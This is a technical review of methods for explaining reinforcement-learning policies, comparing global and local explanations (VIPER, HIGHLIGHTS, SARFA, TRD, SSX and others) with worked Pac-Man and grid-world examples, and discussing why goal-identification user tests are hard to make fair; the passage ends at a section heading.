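# Comparing global and local explanations of reinforcement-learning policies, and why tests based on guessing an agent's goal are hard to make fair

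## Policies, goals, and the difference between global and local explanations

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game or a driving simulator, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Training usually produces a neural network, a mass of learned numbers that nobody can interpret directly. An engineer can watch the agent turn left without knowing why it did so, or what it would do in a corridor it has never entered. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to answer such questions with heat maps laid over a game screen, flow charts, short films of the agent at work, or plain sentences.

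*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no consensus even on how to classify these methods. Evaluating them is harder still. One natural test is to show people an explanation and ask what the agent is trying to achieve. Whether that test is fair depends on what each explanation describes, so the definitions are especially important here.

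### The vocabulary, in a miniature Pac-Man

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents on a simplified Pac-Man with a grid of 10 by 7 cells, one ghost and one pill. Pac-Man eats food in the corridors of a maze. The ghost kills him if it catches him, but once he has eaten the pill, he can eat the ghost. The first agent, EAT, wins by clearing all the food and earns nothing extra for eating the ghost. The second, HUNT, wins by eating the pill and then the ghost, and earns nothing for food. Both agents have the same maze and available moves, and only their rewards differ.

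A *state* is the full situation at one moment, which here means where Pac-Man, the ghost and the pill are, and which food remains. An *action* is a move the agent can make, in this case a step in one of four directions or a pause. The *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It may give a single action, π(s) = a, or a probability for each possible action, π(a|s). Even for a toy game, this rule is too long to write out as a list. Thirty cells of food, each eaten or uneaten, allow about a billion combinations (2³⁰), before counting the positions of Pac-Man and the ghost. A small neural network is therefore used instead of a list, which is why the policy needs explaining.

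A *reward* is the number the agent receives after an action. A *trajectory* is the record of what happened, in order: state, action, reward, next state, and so on. An *episode* is one complete game. Training does not push the agent towards the biggest reward on the very next move. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the agent's aim as the largest expected sum of rewards, and a common version of that sum gives later rewards less weight. The result is the *return* from time t:

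$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.9, and HUNT will eat the ghost ten steps from now for a reward of 1. That reward adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the current return.

The *Q-value* of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action in the current state and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\,\right]$$

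Many agents learn estimates of these values and pick the action with the highest one. But a single Q-value does not show when the agent expects a reward or which reward it expects, as Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*. With γ at 0.9, a Q-value of 0.81 could mean a certain reward of 1 two steps from now or a 90% chance of the same reward one step from now. Someone looking at the Q-value for HUNT also could not tell whether it came from a ghost.

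### Global and local

Explanations are usually divided first by scope. A *global explanation* describes how the policy behaves across its states, while a *local explanation* accounts for what it does in one state, or from that state onward. For EAT, a global explanation might be a short film with moments from several games, and a local one might be a heat map of the board showing which cells most influenced the decision to go left. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) argue for having both, because a local explanation can be detailed about one decision and still give people no information about how the agent behaves in other contexts.

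The pair of terms comes from work on ordinary classifiers, where it has a tidy mathematical form. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026), an explanation is a simple model that closely approximates a complicated one. It is global if the approximation holds over the whole region of inputs that matters for the task. It is local if it holds within a distance r of one particular input x\*, that is, on the set

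$$B_r(x^*) = \{\, x : d(x, x^*) \le r \,\}$$

This definition sets no upper limit on r. One could increase r until the circle covered every input of interest, and the local explanation would become a global one with no obvious point at which it changed.

The distinction also blurs in more practical ways for reinforcement-learning policies. VIPER, a well-known method, trains decision trees to imitate a neural-network policy. A decision tree is a flow chart of tests on the state (is the pill still there? is the ghost to the left?) in which every branch ends in an action. The whole tree describes the policy, and a single branch gives a reason for one decision. Surveys therefore classify VIPER differently. Saulières puts it under explanations of the policy, because the interpretable policy is the main product and the reasons for single actions follow from it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement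 Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) puts it under "feature importance", its heading for explanations of single actions. Both choices are defensible. Luss and colleagues note, though, that not every global method can also explain single decisions. A film of selected moments, for example, doesn't explain what the agent does in a state that isn't in the film.

Researchers can also combine local explanations into a global explanation of the policy. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimates the expected task reward and the expected risk of breaking a safety rule for each state and action. It then groups similar states, averages the estimates within each group, and attaches the averages to a graph of the agent's overall strategy. If nine states in a group carry no risk and the tenth is deadly, the average makes the group look fairly safe. Septon and colleagues avoid this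 by keeping the states separate. They pick out important moments of play and show a bar chart beside each one of the kinds of reward the agent expects there. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a system that either explains a short stretch of play or gives an aggregate over a complete trajectory, depending on what the user needs.

Even when the labels "global" and "local" both fit, the two kinds of explanation may address different questions. *D'BEAST* (2026), a paper on driving agents, includes both. Its global explanation tests whether the driving changes when bad experiences, or the penalties attached to them, are removed from what the agent learned from. Its local explanation looks for the smallest group of bad experiences that accounts for the agent choosing action A over action B in a single decision. Even a perfect understanding of the global explanation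 would not tell a person which experiences account for that choice.

### Coverage and horizon

Splitting the global/local label into two properties clears up much of this confusion. *Coverage* is the number of states an explanation applies to, and *horizon* is how far ahead it looks, from the next action to the end of the episode.

Classifiers have no real equivalent of horizon. A program that labels a photograph is finished once it produces the label, but an agent's action changes the situation it will face next, and the reason for the action often lies in what follows. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) identifies this temporal side as what sets explanation in reinforcement learning apart. Yet the field's categories tend to confuse horizon with the range of states an explanation covers. Milani and colleagues, for example, define "policy-level" explanations as those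 that illustrate long-term behaviour. A policy covers many states, while long-term behaviour covers many time steps, and an explanation can easily cover many of one but few of the other.

Four methods fill the four combinations:

| | Looks to the next action | Looks several steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Covers one state** | SARFA: a heat map of what influenced this move | SSX: intermediate states the policy heads for from here |
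| **Covers many states** | VIPER: a decision tree that imitates the policy | HIGHLIGHTS: short clips from important moments |

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested SARFA, among other methods, on people. SARFA marks the parts of the screen that most influence the agent's next action. In the miniature game, a map with the ghost marked could look much the same whether Pac-Man was chasing the ghost or running from it. SSX, introduced by Luss and colleagues, picks out states within a fixed number of moves of the current one that serve as stepping stones for the policy. VIPER's tree can be consulted in any state but gives only the next move. HIGHLIGHTS shows short stretches of play from states where the choice of action makes a large difference.

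Luss and colleagues compared SSX and VIPER, which differ in both coverage and horizon. If people do better with one of them, the reason might be its coverage, its horizon, or how the explanation looks.

Both properties come in degrees, and for horizon there is a neat way to see how much the degree matters. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, explain one action by listing what the agent can expect at each of the next H steps. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, the part of the Q-value that such a list leaves out is at most

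$$\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

How much of a Q-value a list of forty steps can miss depends on the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, the largest possible Q-value is 10 and the list misses at most 0.15. If γ is 0.99, the largest possible Q-value is 100 and the list can miss up to 67. The same forty steps may therefore account for nearly all of one agent's Q-value and only a minor part of another's, so calling a horizon "long" means little without the value of γ.

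Explanations with low coverage can miss faults that exist only across many choices. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music recommender that performs well except that it answers 10% of requests with the same song. Nothing is wrong with the song, so each single choice is fine. An explanation of any one choice would therefore miss the fault, even if it were accurate and covered the choice's long-term consequences.

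### What "goal" means, and who asks about it

In this research, an agent's "goal" means the reward function used to train it, put into words, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) uses this definition, so the goal of EAT is "eat all the food" and the goal of HUNT is "eat the ghost". The definition is convenient because the researchers wrote the reward function and so know the right answer. But it assumes that the trained agent pursues what its rewards describe, which needs checking in each case.

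A goal in this sense covers the longest timescale of an agent's behaviour. Gyevnar and Towers illustrate this with a soldier in a small grid world who has to protect a villager from skeletons. The soldier's next action is a step north, his sub-goal for the next handful of moves is to cross the nearest bridge, and his goal is to keep the villager safe. Someone might predict the step north correctly without knowing about the villager, or know the goal and still predict the wrong step.

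Roughly two groups of people want such explanations. The first is developers, who want to confirm before release that the agent behaves as intended, and to find out what went wrong after an accident. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) gives a small example from Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The agent sometimes hopped backwards for no apparent reason. The ASQ-IT system lets a person request clips that meet chosen conditions, such as the frog moving down, and look for the cause.

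The other group has to decide whether to rely on an agent or work alongside it. According to Shefin and colleagues, these people must judge whether the agent is behaving correctly or malfunctioning, and so whether to step in. An explanation that suits one group may be useless to the other. Gyevnar and Towers remark that an explanation built for debugging will help a researcher but do little to help end users judge how far to trust the system. The two groups' needs also fall in different parts of the grid. An investigator studying one crash may want a single state explained in depth, while an operator about to hand over the controls needs some idea of what the agent will do in situations nobody has listed.

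All this makes it awkward to ask which method is best. Rachum and colleagues pooled three earlier surveys and sorted the papers by what was being explained: 192 dealt with the policy, 105 with single actions, and only 3 with what the agent is optimising. Yet the 2025 study by Towers and colleagues ranked four methods by goal identification, a test in which people see an explanation and choose the agent's goal from a list. The two methods designed to describe the agent's expected future ranked above the two designed to describe only its next action. They may be better explanations, but a low score could mean either that an explanation is bad or that it is a decent answer to a different question. For example, a heat map can accurately show why Pac-Man turned left without showing what goal the agent is pursuing.

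## How the main explanation methods work

Explanation methods all start from a trained agent, but they need different kinds of access to it. Some need only recordings of its play, while others need its Q-values, the internals of its neural network, or its reward function. These requirements limit where researchers can use a method and affect what a reader could learn from the result. For example, if the labels on a chart come from the reward function, they give the reader information about the goal before a test asks them to guess it.

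### Summarising a whole policy

VIPER turns a neural-network policy into a decision tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced it in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, mainly for safety checks and only secondarily for human readers. Mathematical tools can prove things about a tree that they can't feasibly prove about a large network. The method needs the trained network, which serves as a teacher, and an environment to run it in.

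The obvious approach would be to record the teacher playing and fit a tree to the recording. But the tree will make mistakes, and one wrong turn can lead to a situation that the teacher would never have got into, so the recording has no example of what to do there. VIPER gets around this by collecting examples from the tree's own games. It works in rounds:

1. Play some games. The teacher chooses the moves in the first round, and the latest tree chooses them after that.
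2. For each state that came up, note which action the teacher would take, and add the pair to a growing dataset.
3. Draw a sample from the dataset that favours states where the choice of action matters most.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample.

After the last round, VIPER keeps whichever tree did best in validation. The weight of a state in the sampling step is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

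where V(s) is the return the agent expects from state s if it follows its policy. Suppose Pac-Man expects a return of 8 in each of two states. In an empty corridor, even the worst move leaves him with 7.5, so the weight is 0.5. Next to the ghost, the worst move gets him eaten and leaves him with 0, so the weight is 8. The state next to the ghost is then 16 times as likely to enter the sample. A small tree cannot copy every decision, and the weights push it to copy the ones where an error is expensive. Some networks produce only a probability for each action and no Q-values, in which case VIPER uses log π(a|s) in place of Q(s,a).

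For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran VIPER for 80 rounds of 10 games and got a tree with 769 nodes and a perfect score. DAGGER, an older imitation method without the weights, needed 7,967 nodes to match that score. The teacher took the raw screen as input, but the tree used a short list of numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball. Someone has to supply readable features before VIPER can produce a readable tree, because a tree of tests on single pixels would explain very little.

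Even 769 nodes is far more than most people will read. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees don't achieve the best available trade-off between size and performance, so some of that size is avoidable. A more basic problem, according to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), is that some policies are a poor fit for any decision tree, and the resulting tree performs badly.

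A tree can also play well and still mislead its reader. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. It played perfectly in ordinary tests. They then checked it formally and found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not fail in that case, so an engineer who studied the tree to find the network's faults would have wrongly counted this as one of them.

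HIGHLIGHTS avoids this risk because it shows the agent itself. It needs recordings of play and the agent's Q-values. Septon and colleagues, for example, ran a trained driving agent 2,000 times, saved the recordings, and scored the importance of each state as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The method scores each state by the gap between the best and the worst available action. It picks the states with the largest gaps and cuts a clip of a few consecutive steps around each. Viewers usually see these clips as a short film, though Septon and colleagues used still images when they added a bar chart to each moment.

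HIGHLIGHTS scores states with almost the same formula as VIPER. The two scores are identical if the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, because V(s) then equals the maximum of Q(s,a). VIPER uses the score to decide which states the tree should get right, while HIGHLIGHTS uses it to choose the states people should watch.

Dangerous moments tend to last several steps, so the top of the ranking can fill up with near-copies of one scene. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore skips states that are too similar to ones it has already picked. For Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues also changed the score to the gap between the best and second-best actions. In a state with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0, the original score is 10 because the worst action is much worse than the best. The changed score is only 0.1 because the top two actions are almost equally good. The choice of formula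 therefore affects which scenes appear in the film, though viewers will probably never be told about it.

A large gap also may not mark the most useful moments for someone who wants to know the agent's goal. Luss and colleagues estimated the gaps for their miniature Pac-Man agents. For HUNT, the agent that wins by eating the ghost, the states with the largest gaps had Pac-Man fairly close to the ghost, where a step left could get him eaten but a step up or down would not. The agent must be careful in these states, but it isn't necessarily trying to reach them.

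VIPER and HIGHLIGHTS both leave the reader to work out the general pattern. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to do this instead. The researchers recorded 50 episodes of each agent in small grid worlds, such as one where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. A program logged every observation and action as a sentence, along with the running total of reward. The researchers then gave the log to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and asked it to summarise the policy. They generated ten summaries, converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept the fifth closest to the average, because the closest summaries tended to be too general and the farthest too specific.

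The reader gets a written summary, which for the best door-unlocking agent included the observations that the agent turns towards the nearest key or door once it has found one, and that episodes usually take 15 to 25 steps. The method needs no Q-values and nothing from inside the network, but somebody must write a program to caption the play. The language model can also invent patterns, a risk that Admoni and colleagues acknowledge and tested for with experts' help. And because the prompt described the agent's task, a correct statement of the goal in the summary may have come from the prompt instead of the play.

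### Explaining the next action

A saliency map is a heat map that marks which parts of the input influenced a decision. One way to make one is to hide part of the input, for example by taking a piece off a chessboard or blurring a patch of an Atari screen, and see how the agent's Q-values change. If they change a lot, the hidden part gets a bright colour.

The simple version can highlight features that don't explain the agent's action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this flaw with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position much worse, so a simple map marks it as important. Some maps also highlight a black pawn, because removing it would make a different bishop move more attractive.

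SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution, is their correction. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

Here â is the action that needs explaining. The method hides one feature, which turns the state s into s′, and computes how much the share of â falls:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

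If every action loses the same amount of value, as when White loses the queen, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0. SARFA then leaves out â and compares the shares of the remaining actions before and after. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is 0 if nothing has changed and grows as the two sets of shares move apart. The final score for the feature is

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

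This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low whenever either of them is low.

Suppose an agent can go left, right or up, with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0. It goes left. There is a coin on the left, a trap on the right, and a lamp. Hiding the lamp lowers all three Q-values by 1.

| Hidden feature | Q-values (left, right, up) | Δp | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
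| Lamp | 1, 0, −1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Trap | 2, 3, 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

SARFA removes the lamp from the map completely. It is also meant to dim the trap, since hiding the trap changes the value of going right but not the value of going left. But K falls only to 0.85, and the trap ends up nearly as bright as the coin. This is arguably correct, since the trap is a good reason to avoid going right. Either way, the map shows what attracts the agent and what it avoids in the same colour.

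SARFA needs only the agent's Q-values for the original state and each altered one, so it works on Stockfish, which Puri and colleagues treated as a black box. SARFA's maps helped skilled players solve chess puzzles, but these players already knew that the goal was to win.

*Reward decomposition* explains the same kind of decision by showing what the agent expects to gain from each action. It applies when the reward is a sum of several parts, such as one for driving fast and one for keeping to the right-hand lane. The network learns a separate Q-value for each part c, and the agent adds them up to choose its action:

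$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

In the Pac-Man agents of Septon and colleagues, the components shared the layers that process the image and had separate final layers. The reader sees a bar for each component. Imagine a car that can speed up or move one lane to the right:

| Action | Speed | Right-hand lane | Changing lanes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Move right | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 |

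The car moves right, losing 3 points of speed reward but gaining 3 for the right-hand lane and 1.5 for changing lanes. From the totals alone, a reader would learn only that moving right was better by 1.5 points. With the bars, a reader can also spot an agent that does the right thing for a strange reason, such as a car that reaches the right-hand lane only for the lane-change reward.

There is a strong case that these numbers are faithful, because the agent uses their sum to choose its action. A saliency map, by contrast, comes from an analysis after training and, as Septon and colleagues point out, may not reflect what the network learned. However, the developer must know the separate parts of the reward function and build them into the network before training, so adding bars to a finished agent would mean training it again. The names of the bars, such as "eating blue ghosts", also come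 straight from the reward function.

Reward decomposition explains a single action, but the explanation covers more than one step. Each bar is the total discounted future reward of one kind that the agent expects, so, like an ordinary Q-value, it doesn't show when the agent expects that reward.

### Looking ahead from one state

*Temporal Reward Decomposition*, or TRD, splits the Q-value by time instead of by kind. Towers and colleagues, who introduced it in their 2024 paper on agents' future beliefs, replace the single number with a list:

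$$\Big(\mathbb{E}[R_t],\ \ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}],\ \ \ldots,\ \ \gamma^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[R_{t+N-1}],\ \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^i R_{t+i}\Big]\Big)$$

The first N entries in the list are the expected rewards at each of the next N steps, and the last entry is the expected reward from all later steps combined. The entries add up to the ordinary Q-value.

Their example is a drone with two paths. The upper path leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points, and the lower one has four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up has a Q-value of 3.26 and going down has one of 3.52. The numbers look similar, but the lists do not:

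| Path | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both paths pay 4 points before discounting. The drone goes down because the coins come sooner.

The network needs N + 1 outputs for each action, instead of one, to produce such lists. Training pushes successive predictions to be consistent. If the agent expects a coin in five steps, then one step later it should expect the coin in four. Each list should therefore match the next reward followed by the next state's list, shifted by one place. For very long games, a developer can let each entry cover several steps, which keeps the list short but loses the exact timing of rewards.

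Towers and colleagues took finished Atari agents and trained new ones to imitate them while learning the lists. With 25 future steps, the new agents scored higher than the originals in all three games: 399 against 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders, and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man. But agents with different scores don't behave identically, so strictly speaking, a TRD chart explains the new agent, and only approximately explains the one a developer may already be using.

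The explanation is a chart of expected rewards over the next 40 steps. For Space Invaders, the chart peaks every eight or nine steps, which fits how often the agent can shoot an alien. Rewards in these games are effectively 0 or 1 after clipping, so the height of a peak is also the probability of a reward. The nearest peaks are tall and narrow, and later ones spread over several steps because their timing is less certain. In the 2025 goal-identification study, Towers and colleagues showed participants a written description along with the chart.

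The chart shows when a reward is due but not what will earn it, so a reader has to know the game to connect a peak with an alien. The 40 steps may also leave out much of the Q-value, because these agents used a discount factor of 0.99.

TRD can also be combined with saliency maps. A saliency map normally relates to all future reward at once, but TRD's separate outputs allow one map per time step. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the map for the next step highlighted the area around the ball, while the map for step 40 put more weight on the bricks. TRD can also compare two actions by subtracting one's list of expected rewards from the other's. In the submarine game Seaquest, the difference between firing and waiting peaked early in favour of firing and later in favour of waiting, after which the two lists met, so waiting would only have delayed the reward.

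*Dataset Similarity Explanation*, or DSE, involves no reward predictions at all. It shows a film of what the agent did when it was in a similar situation before. The developer first records a large number of observations and actions. An encoder E, which is a function that turns a screen into a list of numbers, then makes it possible to measure how far apart two screens are. For a new observation ô, the method finds the closest recorded one:

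$$i^* = \arg\min_i \lVert E(o_i) - E(\hat o) \rVert$$

The method plays the recording from that point. At ten frames a second, fifty steps make a five-second clip. To show that events could unfold in more than one way, the method can exclude the stretch it just used and search for another clip.

The results depend heavily on how the encoder measures similarity between screens. If it compares them pixel by pixel, two boards may count as similar because they have the same walls, even if the ghost is in a different corridor. A common alternative is to compress the activity inside the agent's network, so that screens count as similar when the network processes them in similar ways. That requires access to the network, while a pixel-based encoder could work from recordings alone.

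The clip shows real behaviour, so there is no simplified model whose accuracy needs checking. But it was recorded on another occasion, and if the ghost was two cells closer then, the reader may watch a chase that would not happen now. The clip also doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. The 2025 study by Towers and colleagues groups DSE with TRD as methods that explain the future, but DSE shows what happened after a similar moment, while TRD shows the rewards the agent expects to receive.

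### Finding strategic states

*Strategic State eXplanation*, or SSX, looks for states that the policy heads toward on the way to other states. A simple example is Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid divided by walls into four rooms connected by doors. The agent has to reach a goal in the upper right corner. A person giving directions would mention the doors, not every step across a room. Luss and colleagues wanted a method that could find the doors from the policy's movements, without a map showing which cells belong to which room.

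SSX first finds the most likely path between every pair of states. Let f(s, s′) be the probability that the agent, following its policy, goes from state s to state s′ in one step. SSX draws an arrow from s to s′ with length −log f(s, s′), so likely steps are short and unlikely ones are long. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest route between two states is also the most probable. Suppose the agent can go from A to C directly with probability 0.1, or through B in two steps with probability 0.9 each. The direct route has length 2.30, while the route through B has length 0.21 and probability 0.81. SSX therefore uses the route through B, even though it takes more steps. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds these routes, and SSX keeps the probability of each one as p(s, s′).

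SSX next groups the states into *meta-states*, which are clusters such as the rooms. States belong together if the policy has a likely path between them. SSX finds these groups with spectral clustering, which gives each state coordinates so that strongly connected states end up close together. Two cells on either side of a wall may be neighbours on the grid but far apart in these coordinates, because the agent has to walk around through a door.

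Closeness is only half of the criterion. SSX also counts how many paths out of a cluster pass through each state. For a state s and a meta-state Φ, the *out-path count* is

$$C(s,\Phi) = \sum_{\substack{s' \in \Phi \\ s' \neq s}}\ \sum_{s'' \notin \Phi} \mathbf{1}\big[\,s \in T(s',s'')\,\big]$$

T(s′, s″) is the set of states on the most likely path from s′ to s″. The bracket is 1 if s lies on that path and 0 otherwise. The formula counts how many of these paths between the other states in the cluster and the states outside it pass through s.

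Suppose a room has 20 cells besides the one whose count we want, and there are 60 cells outside the room. With one path from each of the 20 cells to each of the 60, there are 1,200 paths out. If the room has a single door, they all go through it, so its count is 1,200. If it has two doors, and the paths to 45 of the outside cells use the north door while the paths to the other 15 use the east door, the north door has a count of 900 and the east door 300. A cell in a far corner that none of these paths cross has a count of 0.

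The clustering combines the two criteria by minimising

$$\sum_{\Phi}\ \sum_{s \in \Phi} \Big[\, \lVert s - c_\Phi \rVert^2 - \eta\, C(s,\Phi) \,\Big]$$

Here s stands for the state's coordinates, c_Φ is the centre of the cluster, and η sets how much the out-path count matters. The count and the clusters depend on each other, so SSX starts with a random assignment. It then moves each state to the cluster where its term is smallest, recalculates the centres, and repeats until the total barely changes. A low η gives clusters of roughly equal size, while a higher one tends to produce a few large clusters. Luss and colleagues report stable results for η values up to 5.

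The researcher chooses the number of clusters. Luss and colleagues chose it so that the result made sense to people. That is reasonable for a tool meant to help people, but it means the output already reflects some human judgement about what a good explanation looks like.

With the clusters in place, SSX picks the *strategic states* g₁ to g_m of each one by maximising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} C(g_i,\Phi)\ -\ \lambda \sum_{i<j} \max\big(p(g_i,g_j),\ p(g_j,g_i)\big)$$

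The left-hand sum favours states that lie on many paths out. The right-hand sum, weighted by λ, penalises picking two states that the agent can easily move between. Without this penalty, the method would tend to pick a door and then the cell directly in front of it.

Trying every combination would take too long, so SSX chooses *greedily*, adding at each step the state that raises the total most. In the room with two doors, suppose λ is 1,000. SSX picks the north door first, with a count of 900. Suppose the cell in front of it has a count of 800, and the agent moves from there to the door with probability 0.9. The penalty is then 900, so adding the cell would lower the total by 100. The east door has a count of only 300, but if the most likely path between the doors has a probability of 0.05, the penalty is 50 and adding the door raises the total by 250. SSX therefore adds the east door. In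 their experiments, Luss and colleagues kept adding states as long as each one raised the total by at least 10%.

Greedy selection can go badly wrong in some problems, but it is reasonably safe here because the objective is *submodular*, meaning that adding a state helps less when more states have already been selected. Luss and colleagues prove this by showing that as the set grows, a new state's out-path count stays the same while its penalties never decrease.

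In Four Rooms, SSX's four clusters matched the four rooms nearly perfectly, and the strategic states were the doors. Where a room had two doors and one led directly to the room with the goal, SSX picked that door first. This ordering comes from the policy, because the walls alone give no reason to prefer either door.

VIPER explains the same policy very differently. It groups cells by the action the agent takes there, so all the "up" cells belong together, wherever they are. In the lower left room, "up" cells separated patches of "right" cells. VIPER's rules lead to the goal just as reliably but are hard to describe in a sentence, which Luss and colleagues compare to missing the forest for the trees.

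In the cluster that contains the final goal, SSX takes the goal state as given instead of calculating a strategic state. In Four Rooms, it therefore finds the doors but is given the goal cell in the upper right corner, which matters for any test about goals.

SSX can process every state in Four Rooms, but most games are too large for this. It therefore normally uses a *local approximation*, which considers only the states that the agent can reach from the current state within N moves. For the miniature Pac-Man, Luss and colleagues give N as 8 in their main text and as 6 in their list of settings. With five possible actions, eight moves could in theory lead to 5⁸, or 390,625, states, but the actual number is far smaller because Pac-Man and the ghost keep returning to earlier positions. The number grows as if there were only two or three actions, which would give between 256 and 6,561 states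 after eight moves.

SSX is a local method when its explanation covers only the states within N moves of a starting point, as in Pac-Man. A strategic state is then a near-term target and may be far from the end of the game. The clustering and the choice of strategic states are not specific to a single starting point, and in Four Rooms the explanation covers the entire policy.

The choice of N also affects the explanation. Luss and colleagues varied N from 3 to 6 and compared the top strategic states. Pac-Man's position differed by 0.70 to 1.29 cells on average, and the ghost's by 0.88 to 2.59. The ghost's position was bound to vary more because the ghost moves at random. They also removed three random pieces of food from the starting board, which moved Pac-Man by 0.63 cells. These distances are small, but a single cell can matter in a maze if it puts Pac-Man on the other side of a junction.

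The reader sees rows of game boards. Each row shows several states from one cluster and ends with the strategic state, on a pink background. The reader has to compare the boards to work out what changes on the way to that state. In the game Door-Key, for example, an agent must find a key before it can get through a locked door. The first row for this agent ends with it facing the key, and a later row ends with it holding the key. For a second agent, whose door is closed but unlocked, the rows lead to the door and then through it, and the key is never a target.

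SSX needs a way to simulate the policy and the environment together, because it relies on where each action can lead and how likely each outcome is. It doesn't need Q-values or anything from inside the network. In Pong, the researchers didn't have the opponent's rule for moving, so they had to estimate the paths by running the game many times.

### Coverage, horizon, medium and access

Differences in access make direct comparison awkward. A researcher can apply VIPER, HIGHLIGHTS, SARFA or SSX to a finished agent, given its Q-values and a simulator, but reward decomposition and TRD require a different network. To compare all of them on one agent, the researcher has to plan for that requirement before training, or retrain the agent and check that it still behaves the same way.

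| Method | Coverage | Horizon | What the reader sees | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | All states, approximately | Next action | Decision tree | Policy and environment to run; Q-values or action probabilities |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Selected moments from many games | Length of a clip | Short film or still images | Recorded play; Q-values |
| SySLLM | Many recorded episodes | Up to a whole episode | Written summary | Recorded play and rewards; a captioning program |
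| SARFA | One state | Next action | Heat map | Q-values for the original and altered states |
| Reward decomposition | One state | Next action, with all future reward added up by kind | Bar chart | Separate parts of the reward function; a special network |
| TRD | One state | N separate steps, often 40 | Chart, sometimes with text | Rewards during training; a special network |
| DSE | One state | Length of a clip | Video from a similar moment | Recorded play; often the network's internal activity |
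| SSX | States within N moves, or all states in a small game | Up to N moves | Rows of boards, each with a target | Simulator for the policy and environment; the goal state if it is in range |

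## Choosing the question that participants must answer

These methods show people very different things, so the choice of test question can decide which method does best. A decision tree is very helpful for predicting the agent's next move but probably not for naming its goal. A chart of expected rewards may be more helpful for naming the goal than for predicting the next move. Researchers first have to decide whether to ask people anything at all, and then choose a question that suits the purpose of the explanation.

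### Tests with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests of explanations into three levels. In the most demanding, people do a real task. For example, doctors might use an explanation while diagnosing patients, and researchers would check whether they make fewer mistakes. A less demanding test keeps the essential part of the task but simplifies it enough for ordinary volunteers to replace the doctors. The least demanding involves no people. Researchers measure a stand-in for quality, such as the size of a decision tree, and assume that smaller trees are easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this works best once experiments with people have shown that the type of model is understandable.

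Most work on explaining reinforcement learning includes no user studies. Milani and colleagues found them in only 16 of the 74 papers (22%) in the 2024 version of their survey, as Towers and colleagues report. Saulières later found a similar share, 55 of 238 papers (23%).

Identifying the goal of a Pac-Man agent is a simplified task that nobody needs to do in practice, though an engineer may well need to identify the goal of a warehouse robot.

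### Which explanation do you prefer?

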